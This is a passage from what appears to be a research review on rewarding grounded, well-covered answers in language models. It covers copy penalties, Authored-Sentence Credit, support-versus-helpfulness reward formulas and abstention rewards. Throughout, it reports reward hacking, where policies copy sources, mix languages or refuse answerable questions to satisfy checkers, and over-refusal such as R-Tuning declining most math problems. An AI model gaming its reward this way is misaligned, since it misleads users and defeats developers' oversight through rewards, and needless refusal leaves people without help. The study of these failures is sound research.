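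The KL penalty (β = 0.04) held copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and the refusal rate more than doubled. Pham and colleagues doubt that another β would have solved the problem, because a larger value reduces both the shortcuts and the genuine improvements.

The copy penalty lowered the reward by 0.071 times the share of copied words. They chose 0.071 because it was the gap between s_c and s_a in the model's own answers to the training questions, so a copied sentence would on average earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined 64.5% of the questions. The reward still averaged 92.0, so the checker must have scored most of these refusals as supported. Across all the models and datasets in the study, nearly half of the refusals under this penalty were to questions that the passages at least partly answered, according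 to an AI judge.

DPO also increased copying. Even when trained only on pairs whose two answers copied almost equally, the model copied 44.9% of its words, up from 38.8%. The winner in those pairs was just the better-supported answer, so it apparently takes very little to push a model towards its source's wording.

### Credit only for authored sentences

The fix that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes what earns a reward and what GRPO compares. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

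- Copying: fewer than half its words are copied.
- Emptiness: the checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- Support: the checker accepts it when given the passages.

The credit for a sentence depends on p, the checker's estimated probability that the passages support it. The credit is 1 + log₂ p when p is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. For example, the credit is 0.14 at p = 0.55, 0.58 at p = 0.75, and 0.93 at p = 0.95.

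ASC then applies GRPO's calculation to sentences instead of whole answers. It compares each sentence's credit with the credits of all sentences in the group of eight answers and assigns the result to every token in that sentence.

In the paper's example, one answer has two good authored sentences and a copied one, and another has two good authored sentences and an unsupported one. The share of supported sentences is 1 for the first answer and 2/3 for the second, so GRPO gives every sentence in the first answer +1 and every sentence in the second −1. This encourages the copied sentence and discourages two good ones. With ASC, the four good sentences each get a credit of 1 (if the checker is certain of them) and the other two get 0. The mean credit is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each good sentence receives about +0.7 and each of the other two about −1.4.

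Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence failing any of the tests always gets the lowest value in its group, and that this value is negative whenever another sentence earns credit. GRPO, by contrast, would have raised the probability of copied sentences almost as often as that of authored, supported and non-empty ones (72.0% versus 75.5% of the time, counting only sentences whose probability it would have changed).

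### How well it worked

The team trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on ASQA and RAGTruth questions, then tested each on those two datasets and three others. Across the 20 model-dataset combinations, ASC reduced the unsupported share of authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%.

The second figure matters more because the other methods lowered the error rate nearly as much, by 31% to 36%, but generally while copying more, refusing more or writing less. The table shows averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. The sentence reward also compares individual sentences, but it credits any supported sentence, including copied and empty ones.

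| Training | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, but a reader who asked that model a question would usually get no answer.

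The error rates come from a different judge, Gemma-4-31B, which wasn't used in training. A sentence counted as unsupported only if Gemma rejected it with near certainty, so these rates are lower than the training checker's. People also labelled sentences from 250 answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 250 by its ASC-trained version, without knowing which model wrote them. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's. This is a relative drop of about 25%, compared with 38% in Gemma's figures for the same model and dataset, so the improvement is real but Gemma's figures may overstate it.

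Better grounding did not make readers like the answers much more. Two AI judges rated ASC's answers about equal to the starting model's. People preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 comparisons and the starting model's in 12, and the rest were ties. The other methods all earned a higher reward than the starting model, but neither AI judge preferred their answers to the starting model's.

Each test seems necessary. Removing the copying test raised the copied share for Qwen3.5-9B from 22.2% to 33.3%, above its starting level. Without the emptiness test, the error rate on ExpertQA, a dataset not used in training, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

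### What the three tests can miss

The proof covers only sentences that fail a test, so a policy could still exploit anything the tests miss. The copying test compares exact words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored. Pham and colleagues looked for near-copies and found fewer after ASC training than before it in 17 of the 20 combinations, but a larger model or one trained for longer might learn to pass the test this way.

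The other two tests depend on the checker, and current checkers make many mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested Bespoke-MiniCheck on four sets of summaries with human labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported summaries, was 73.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. On FaithBench, a set built from articles on which checkers tended to disagree, it scored 55.7%. These figures are for whole summaries, while ASC checks one sentence at a time. However, splitting the summaries into claims did not improve accuracy on average (71.2%).

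ASC also does little to encourage refusals. The trained models answered most of the questions that the starting models had correctly refused because the passages didn't contain an answer. On those questions, Gemma usually preferred the refusal.

All the experiments supplied passages with the question. ASC can't be applied unchanged to answers from memory, because both the copying and support tests need a source. The team also trained each rival method only once per model, and tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

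### One penalty after another

Developers of a commercial model also ran into copying. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes INS-S1, a family of models for insurance questions from the Chinese company Ant Group. Part of the models' reward came from Vectara's HHEM, a checker that scores whether a source supports a summary.

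The first version of the reward used only the HHEM score, and the model started copying the prompt word for word. When the team added a penalty for phrases that overlapped with the prompt, the model began mixing Chinese and English, apparently because a phrase in another language doesn't match the prompt. A third version required one language throughout, and the answers fell into repetitive patterns. The fourth version also penalised repetition.

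Zhu and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate fell from 2.8% to 0.6% with training. But HHEM both supplied the reward and measured this rate. Tamber and colleagues found that an open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 65.8% on whole summaries. Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the documents. On Vectara's harder test, which has longer and more technical texts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had rates above 10%.

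A comparison on real customer questions is more reassuring. After the same final tuning for customer service, the largest INS-S1 model was factually correct 92.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. The difference reflects all of INS-S1's training, though, and the paper doesn't isolate the contribution of the four reward versions.

Developers can sometimes guess the shortcut in advance. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) rewards a search agent for citing documents that contain every step needed for its answer. Since the agent could earn this reward by citing everything it retrieved, it also loses points for irrelevant citations.

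A language model can automate the search for new shortcuts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses one to read 32 of the policy's answers every five training steps and write a penalty for any suspicious habit that the reward model seems to favour. In a clinical counselling task, this produced 20 penalties. When the policy was trained without them, over 90% of its final replies showed at least one of the penalised habits, with an average of more than four per reply. Adding the penalties reduced that average to below two, though the most common habits never disappeared. The rewards came from human preferences, not a support checker, so the result is only indirect evidence about copying.

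Each of these penalties blocks only one known shortcut. ASC is less exposed to new shortcuts because a sentence gets no reward unless it passes every test, but it still relies on its designers having thought of the right tests.

### When copying is the better answer

Sometimes a reader wants the exact words. A customer who asks what a clause in an insurance policy says is better off with the clause than with a paraphrase, and the same is true for statutes, contracts and dosage instructions. In an insurance policy, "cash value" and "sum assured" are different amounts, and Zhu and colleagues trained their model on questions with wrong options that swapped such terms.

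Rewording can introduce errors even in simple cases. One passage used by Pham and colleagues says that California does not tax California Lottery winnings but does tax winnings from elsewhere. When asked about the tax rate, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B wrote that "California does not tax lottery winnings". This is too broad, whereas a sentence copied from the passage would have kept the qualification.

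ASC would also score the plain answer about the bridge too low. If the council's notice uses the wording given at the start, "Repairs should take about eight weeks" is entirely copied, and so are six of the eight words in the sentence about the inspection. Only "It closed on 3 March" could earn credit. In the polished answer, the sentence about road salt earns nothing, but "Repairs should take only about eight weeks" counts as authored because "only" breaks up every copied run of five words. Each answer could earn credit for one sentence, whereas the simple share of supported sentences ranks the pair correctly, giving the plain answer 1 and the polished one 0.5. Pham and colleagues designed ASC for longer answers that draw on several passages, where a model has to do more than repeat a notice.

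Other researchers train models to copy more. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that the models that copied most in RAGTruth hallucinated least. They used DPO to train models to prefer answers with a lot of copied text over ordinary ones. Llama-3-8B then answered 92.8% of questions correctly on FaithEval, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. The passages in FaithEval contradict well-known facts, and the correct answer is the one in the passage.

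The comparison favours their method because 241 of its 365 training examples came from FaithEval, though not from the part used for testing. The team also added the correct final answer to the winning text in many pairs and wrong answers to some of the losing ones, so they trained the model to do more than copy. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a model that relies this heavily on its source will repeat the source's mistakes.

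Copied text is easy to check when the model marks it as a quotation, because a program can search for the same words in the source. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote trusted documents for this reason and increased verbatim quotation by up to 130%. A developer could check marked quotations this way and apply ASC only to the rest of the answer, although none of these teams tested the combination.

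Even when an application wants verbatim quotation, the quotations have to answer the question. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO produced plenty of copied text, but the answers contained far fewer of the facts that people had asked for. This gives reason to doubt the paper's suggestion that an ordinary support reward already suits such applications.

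## Should support be one weight in the score or a condition on it?

Developers who can measure support must still decide how much of it to give up for a more helpful answer. Making full support a condition tends to produce better-supported answers that leave more out, so the choice depends largely on whether errors or omissions would harm the reader more.

### Four rules and three answers

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to summarise the council's full inspection report on the Mill Lane footbridge. The policy writes three answers. The brief one makes 3 claims, all supported by the report. The detailed one makes 20 claims, 18 of them supported. The embellished one also makes 20, but only 10 are supported. A reward model without access to the report then scores how helpful each answer seems.

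Let s be the supported share of an answer's claims and h its helpfulness score. A developer can combine them in four ways:

- A weighted sum adds them, for example as 0.3s + 0.7h.
- A multiplier uses s × h.
- An all-or-nothing gate gives h if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise.
- A constrained objective maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average share of unsupported claims below a cap. In practice, each answer scores h − λ(1 − s), and training adjusts the penalty λ until the policy meets the cap.

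| Answer | s | h | Weighted sum | Multiplier | Gate | Constrained, when λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Embellished | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

No two rules give the same ranking. The weighted sum ranks the embellished answer first, because its extra helpfulness over the detailed answer adds 0.14 and its weaker support subtracts only 0.12. The multiplier ranks the detailed answer first but still places the embellished one above the brief one. The gate ranks the brief answer first and scores the other two zero, although one has two unsupported claims and the other has ten. With λ at 2, the constrained objective ranks the detailed answer first and the embellished one last.

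Developers also combine these rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps a weighted sum but sets it to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more. For the bridge report, a developer could make the closing date and the repair time essential and give everything else a weight. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies the reward by factors that never reach zero, so no single kind of flaw can wipe out the whole score.

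Experiments on tasks with checkable answers mostly favour conditions over sums. *H²R* (2026) gives a mathematics model extra reward for good reasoning steps. Accuracy was 45.7% when only correct answers could get the extra reward, 41.3% when wrong answers could get some of it, and 39.1% with no condition. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a program checker with a second model that can detect cheating. On a task where cheating the checker was easy, adding the two scores still rewarded programs that cheated, while multiplying them cut that reward to zero. On a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference.

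Those tasks have a clear right answer, whereas support in a long text is a matter of degree. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that a multiplier and a gate are the same thing when the score can only be 0 or 1. With the graded scores of ordinary RLHF, hard thresholds did worse than a multiplier and made answers too short.

### How a cap sets the penalty

The constrained objective entered RLHF through work on harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised the first score subject to a limit on the second. Their constraint was harm, not factuality, but the method works for any cost a developer can measure. For support, the problem becomes

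maximise H subject to U ≤ c

where H is average helpfulness, U is the average share of unsupported claims and c is the cap. The Lagrangian combines the goal and the constraint in one formula:

L = H − λ(U − c), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between two steps. The first changes the policy to raise L. The second changes λ, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(U − c))

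Here η sets the size of the change. The penalty grows when the policy makes too many unsupported claims, putting U above the cap c, and shrinks when U is below c, so that helpfulness counts for more. At any moment this is a weighted sum, but the developer chooses the cap and training determines the weight.

In the example, the embellished answer scores highest when λ is below 0.5, the detailed one between 0.5 and 5, and the brief one above 5. With a cap of 10%, a policy can give the detailed answer every time. With a cap of 5%, λ moves towards 5, and the best policy gives the detailed answer half the time and the brief one otherwise. A cap of zero leaves only the brief answer.

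Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint as a condition on every answer, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. Under an average, a chatbot could meet a 5% cap on unsupported claims by inventing everything in one answer out of 20. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even the average constraint.

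Still, three rounds of training with this method cut the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable penalty with seven fixed ones between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty, according to GPT-4. Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harm separately (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

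Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, applied the idea to hallucination in models that answer questions about images. Volunteers first checked claims about each image. Some errors are obvious, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, but a claim that a boat is wooden may be hard to disprove from a photograph. The model received a larger penalty for a wrong answer when fewer volunteers had judged the corresponding claim correctly. Training then maximised accuracy while trying to keep the average penalty below 0.1. The team left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation because it would have cancelled the differences between penalties.

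Across three models, accuracy on the hard-to-spot errors was 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points higher than after training on accuracy alone. It was 1.3 to 4.1 points higher than with the better of two fixed penalties, although a fixed penalty gave slightly better overall accuracy for two models. A cap of 0.1 also worked better than a cap of zero, under which the penalty can never shrink. But the capped quantity still averaged between 0.11 and 0.15 on the test questions, so none of the models met the cap on them.

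### Rewarding an answer for what it should contain

A support condition penalises unsupported claims but not omissions. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to account for omissions with a checklist for each question. Two language models independently listed what a good answer should include, marking each point as required or optional, and a third merged the lists. An answer that covers all the required points earns 0.8, and only then can optional points add as much as 0.2 more.

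The team trained two models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a source document. They compared five rewards, where G is 1 if an answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, and C is the checklist score:

- Grounding only: G
- Grounding with general measures of richness: G plus small bonuses for the number of supported sentences and for beating the starting model's answer in an AI judge's view
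- Half and half: 0.5G + 0.5C
- Soft mixture: 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1 if the judge prefers the answer to the starting model's
- Checklist only: C

In the mixtures, an answer with even one unsupported sentence still gets no grounding credit, but it keeps its credit for coverage. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, plus the win rate against a fixed model on creative-writing prompts.

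| Model and reward | Grounding | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
| Grounding and general richness | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.206 |
| Half and half | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.180 |
| Soft mixture | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.292 |
| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.376 |
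| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.016 |
| Grounding and general richness | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.024 |
| Half and half | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.028 |
| Soft mixture | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.058 |
| Checklist only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.056 |

On Qwen3-4B, rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but cut coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. It also halved the win rate in creative writing, so the model's caution had spread to a task where most sentences need no source. Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage to 0.546 but lowered grounding to 0.097. The soft mixture improved on the starting model on every reported measure, but it raised grounding less than a third as much as rewarding grounding alone did.

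The trade-off was much weaker on the DeepSeek model. The half-and-half reward scored almost as well on grounding as the grounding-only reward (0.499 and 0.512), with nearly three times the coverage. Wang and colleagues recommend the soft mixture because it was the only reward that improved both grounding and creative writing on both models. A developer who wanted only factual answers from the DeepSeek model would do better with the half-and-half reward.

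These averages include biographies that the models had to write from memory, and those almost never passed the grounding test. On questions that came with a source document, two AI judges found, on average, that the Qwen model's answers were fully supported 44% of the time before training, 58% after training with the soft mixture and 81% after training on grounding alone. So even when the model had the source, about four in ten of its answers after the soft mixture contained at least one unsupported sentence.

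Wang and colleagues also write that multiplying coverage by grounding hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks, but they give no figures for such a reward. Their results compare grounding alone with various sums, so they don't show how a multiplier or a cap would have performed.

### A customer support agent

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier in a system that now serves real customers. The agent answers questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The team had thousands of past replies by human operators to train on, but the operators could see records that the agent couldn't. An agent that imitates these replies may learn to promise a payment date it can't check.

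A separate AI agent checked 8,680 claims in the operators' replies against the company's documents and the customer records available to the support agent. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because about a third of its warnings in a test were false alarms. Editors used the unsupported claims to find gaps in the documents, and the supported claims became the target for coverage.

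The reward combined coverage, c, with precision, p, which measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its own claims. The first version used their harmonic mean, 2pc / (p + c), which is low whenever either score is low. The team found that low coverage also weakened the incentive to remove unsupported claims, and replaced the harmonic mean with

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

For an answer with c = 0.2, raising precision from 0.8 to 1 increases the harmonic mean only from 0.32 to 0.33, but increases the new score from 0.35 to 0.44. The new formula also gives some credit to a well-supported answer that covers none of the operator's points, which may happen when the answer solves the problem in another way.

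The table shows results on 500 past conversations. Flagged answers include those that make unsupported claims and those that break company rules, for example by telling an invited friend about the inviter's bonus.

| Reward | Flagged answers (%) | Customer's need addressed (%) | Requests answered in text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Coverage only | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
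| Harmonic mean | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| Harmonic mean, search bonus and rule penalty | 17.2 | 59.1 | 79.8 |
| Precision multiplier, search bonus and rule penalty | 12.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| Final reward | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

Changing the formula cut flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3% without making the agent noticeably less useful. Most of the later gain in usefulness came from ten specific checks that the team wrote after support experts reviewed 674 answers. An agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5 had 13.6% of its answers flagged and addressed the customer's need more often (80.4%), but answered only 60.2% of requests in text. GPT-5.5 judged answers during both training and testing. Three other judges also rated the reward-trained agent as more accurate than the imitator, though the error rates they found for it ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%.

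Live tests give stronger evidence. In a nine-day trial, experts found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the reward-trained agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitation-trained agent's. The company then compared the reward-trained agent with its old rule-based bot in about 35,000 conversations. The share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operators spent 30.4% less time per customer. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which matters because a conversation can close without the problem being solved. Customer satisfaction didn't change significantly. The comparison covers the whole system, including better documents and tools, so we can't tell from it how much the reward contributed.

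### Costly errors and costly omissions

The case for a strict condition is strongest when a reader will act on the answer and can't easily check it. Someone told about an invented exclusion in an insurance policy has no reason to ask a follow-up question, as they might after an incomplete answer. Under a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can always outweigh the invention. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found a similar tradeoff between helpfulness and harm. They trained models on a weighted sum of 89 criteria, and increasing the weight on fulfilling requests made the answers both more helpful and more harmful.

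Omissions can be as dangerous as unsupported claims. A summary of a drug leaflet that leaves out an interaction but makes no unsupported claims would get full marks under a reward for grounding alone. Where a good answer has to include particular facts, the reward needs something like a checklist of them, and making support a strict condition can discourage a model from covering them.

Making support a condition magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, a perfect answer with 20 claims passes only 67% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the same answer loses only about 2% of its support score on average. GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails the condition, because they all get the same reward.

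The success of Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, is compatible with the results for grounding alone because its test is more lenient. It rejects only answers that the documents contradict, whereas Wang and colleagues required evidence for every factual sentence. Chen and colleagues also stopped training with Binary RAR if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. When they turned VeriScore into an all-or-nothing reward with a threshold of 0.5, the answers still got worse, so a yes-or-no score doesn't prevent the problem by itself.

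Applying the condition to smaller pieces of text avoids much of the conflict. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, trained a model to describe images and scored each part of a sentence separately. Any part that mentioned an object not in the picture received a penalty, whatever else it got right, but the rest of the description kept its credit. After training, the model mentioned 73.7% of the real objects, up from 64.3%, and its hallucination rate fell from 15.1% to 13.4%. With ordinary GRPO, which gives the whole description one score, a combined measure of faithfulness and coverage fell from 73.2 to 66.5. Objects in a picture are easier to list than facts in a report, so a checker for text would probably make more mistakes.

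A developer can also enforce the condition outside the reward. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent, notes that hard constraints are difficult to train into a model, so developers usually enforce them by discarding answers that fail. The customer support team applied a similar constraint to its whole system. It aimed to automate as many conversations as possible while keeping critical errors below 5% of those that experts reviewed, and the experts found critical errors in 0.7%. For high-stakes uses, a developer could train with a soft mixture and then check every answer before the user sees it. With the Qwen model, that check would reject about four in ten answers to questions with a source document, and the system would then have to try again or decline to answer.

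## Can training reward a model for saying it does not know?

Training can teach a model to admit ignorance if doing so earns a higher reward than a bad guess. Suppose the resident asks why the cables on the Mill Lane footbridge corroded. The council's notice gives no cause, so the faithful reply is to tell the resident that. Declining to answer, or saying that one doesn't know, is called abstention. Most tests of language models and many training rewards give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer.

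### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other facts in ordinary text. The team argues that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

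Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual grading discourages this. A correct answer gets 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, more than an abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with hallucinations.

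The same arithmetic works for any reward. Let a be the reward for a correct answer, b the reward for abstaining and c the reward for a wrong answer, with a greater than c. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

p × a + (1 − p) × c > b

which rearranges to

p > (b − c) / (a − c)

If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining and a wrong answer both earn 0, the threshold probability for guessing is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set the rewards for a correct answer, abstaining and a wrong answer at 1, 0 and −1, which gives a threshold of (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1/2. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used 2, 1 and −1, which gives (1 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 2/3. Doubling all three rewards, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the threshold unchanged, because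 it depends only on where the reward for abstaining lies between the other two.

In a proposal they did not test, Kalai and colleagues use the rule in reverse. They would choose a threshold t, deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake, and state both numbers in the question. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. If the test doesn't state the threshold, models can't adjust to it, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher may depend on the penalty. They want the main benchmarks to use these penalties because a separate hallucination test will have little influence while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing.

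Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention when the search finds nothing.

### What a reward for correct answers does to refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of a zero threshold. They trained four small open models with PPO on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then gave the models problems with no solution, such as one missing a necessary number. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell.

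The reward came from checking answers, so this experiment provides no direct evidence about human preferences. But it shows that training can remove justified refusals without anyone intending it.

Shi and colleagues largely reversed the effect by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unsolvable problems in that set. Its accuracy on ordinary problems fell by up to seven percentage points, depending on the test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

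This training teaches a model to notice missing information, which the question about corrosion requires. It does less to teach a model to say when it does not know, because refusing a solvable problem earns no reward even when the model cannot solve it. The same Qwen model also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but the set contained no answerable ones, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

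### Making abstention worth more than a mistake

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on factual questions. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, so the threshold for abstaining takes effect without the model stating its confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a group of eight answers has one correct, five wrong and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5. The abstentions are above average, so training makes them more likely. If five were correct and one wrong, the average would be +0.5 and training would make abstentions less likely. When everything except a correct answer earns −1, training treats abstentions and wrong answers the same.

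The table shows results for the Llama model on CRAG, the question set it trained on, when it also received retrieved documents. R-Tuning, an earlier method, samples 256 answers to each training question and changes the target answer to "I don't know" if none is correct. It then trains the model to imitate the targets.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
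| Imitating correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| GRPO, 1 if correct and −1 otherwise | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL (1, 0 and −1) | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

TruthRL's accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the two-valued reward, but its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower, so it avoided more than five mistakes for each correct answer it lost. Without retrieved documents, the model's correct answers across four sets of questions fell from 32.1% to 31.0% and its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, so it had mostly replaced mistakes with abstentions.

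Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which provides a direct test of the threshold rule.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold (%) | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

A higher threshold produced more abstentions and fewer mistakes, as the rule predicts. The team recommends a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the highest "truthfulness" score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But that score counts a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a mistake as −1, the same values as the recommended reward. If the score gave half a point for an abstention, the reward of 0.5 would score higher, by about 52 to 49. The best setting depends on how much a mistake would harm the reader.

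The threshold describes the behaviour the reward favours, but training can end with the model still far from that behaviour. Ren and colleagues trained two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Besides the 2, 1 and −1 for the answer, their reward includes one point for the right format and up to one point for the share of facts in the reasoning that a knowledge source supports. If those two parts are the same whether or not the model abstains, the threshold is still two thirds.

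On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, one of these models gave 234 wrong answers before training and 173 after, while its refusals rose from 61 to 122. The number of correct answers stayed at five. A model that could judge its chances would have refused nearly all 300 questions, but this one still attempted 178. The same model trained with TruthRL's reward refused 38% of the questions, compared with 41% with this reward, so the higher threshold made little difference here.

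### Refusing too much

A model can avoid mistakes by refusing questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unlike the factual questions used in training. The original Llama model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, it refused 91.3% and solved 2.4%. After TruthRL, it refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

Of the two trained models, R-Tuning had the lower error rate, at 6.4% compared with 12.7%, but it was almost useless for the task. An error rate can therefore mislead unless the abstention rate, and preferably the share of correct answers, is reported with it. KnowRL may have a similar problem, since its released model refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026).

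R-Tuning may fail on GSM8K because the model imitates a fixed set of refusals. The questions a model can answer also change during training. Wei and colleagues tried a version of TruthRL that gave the model a full point for abstaining on questions the starting model had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. This lowered the truthfulness score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the list of those questions becoming outdated as the model trained.

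### Why preferences push the other way

In these experiments, the developer chose the rewards. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns them from raters' choices, and guessing is rewarded more when raters miss mistakes. Suppose raters give 1 to an answer that seems correct, 0 to an abstention and −1 to an answer they recognise as wrong. If they catch only one wrong answer in five, a wrong answer scores 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 on average. Guessing then scores higher than abstaining even when the guess has no chance of being right. For guessing to score higher only when the answer is more likely right than wrong, as it would if raters caught every mistake, an abstention would have to score 0.8, nearly as much as a correct answer.

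Raters also seem to dislike hedging in itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found expressions such as "I think" and "perhaps" in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones across four preference datasets. Emphatic expressions such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters did not prefer certainty in general. The difference in hedging is small, but a reward model trained on these datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings were scored without an answer attached, so the gap may be narrower for complete answers.

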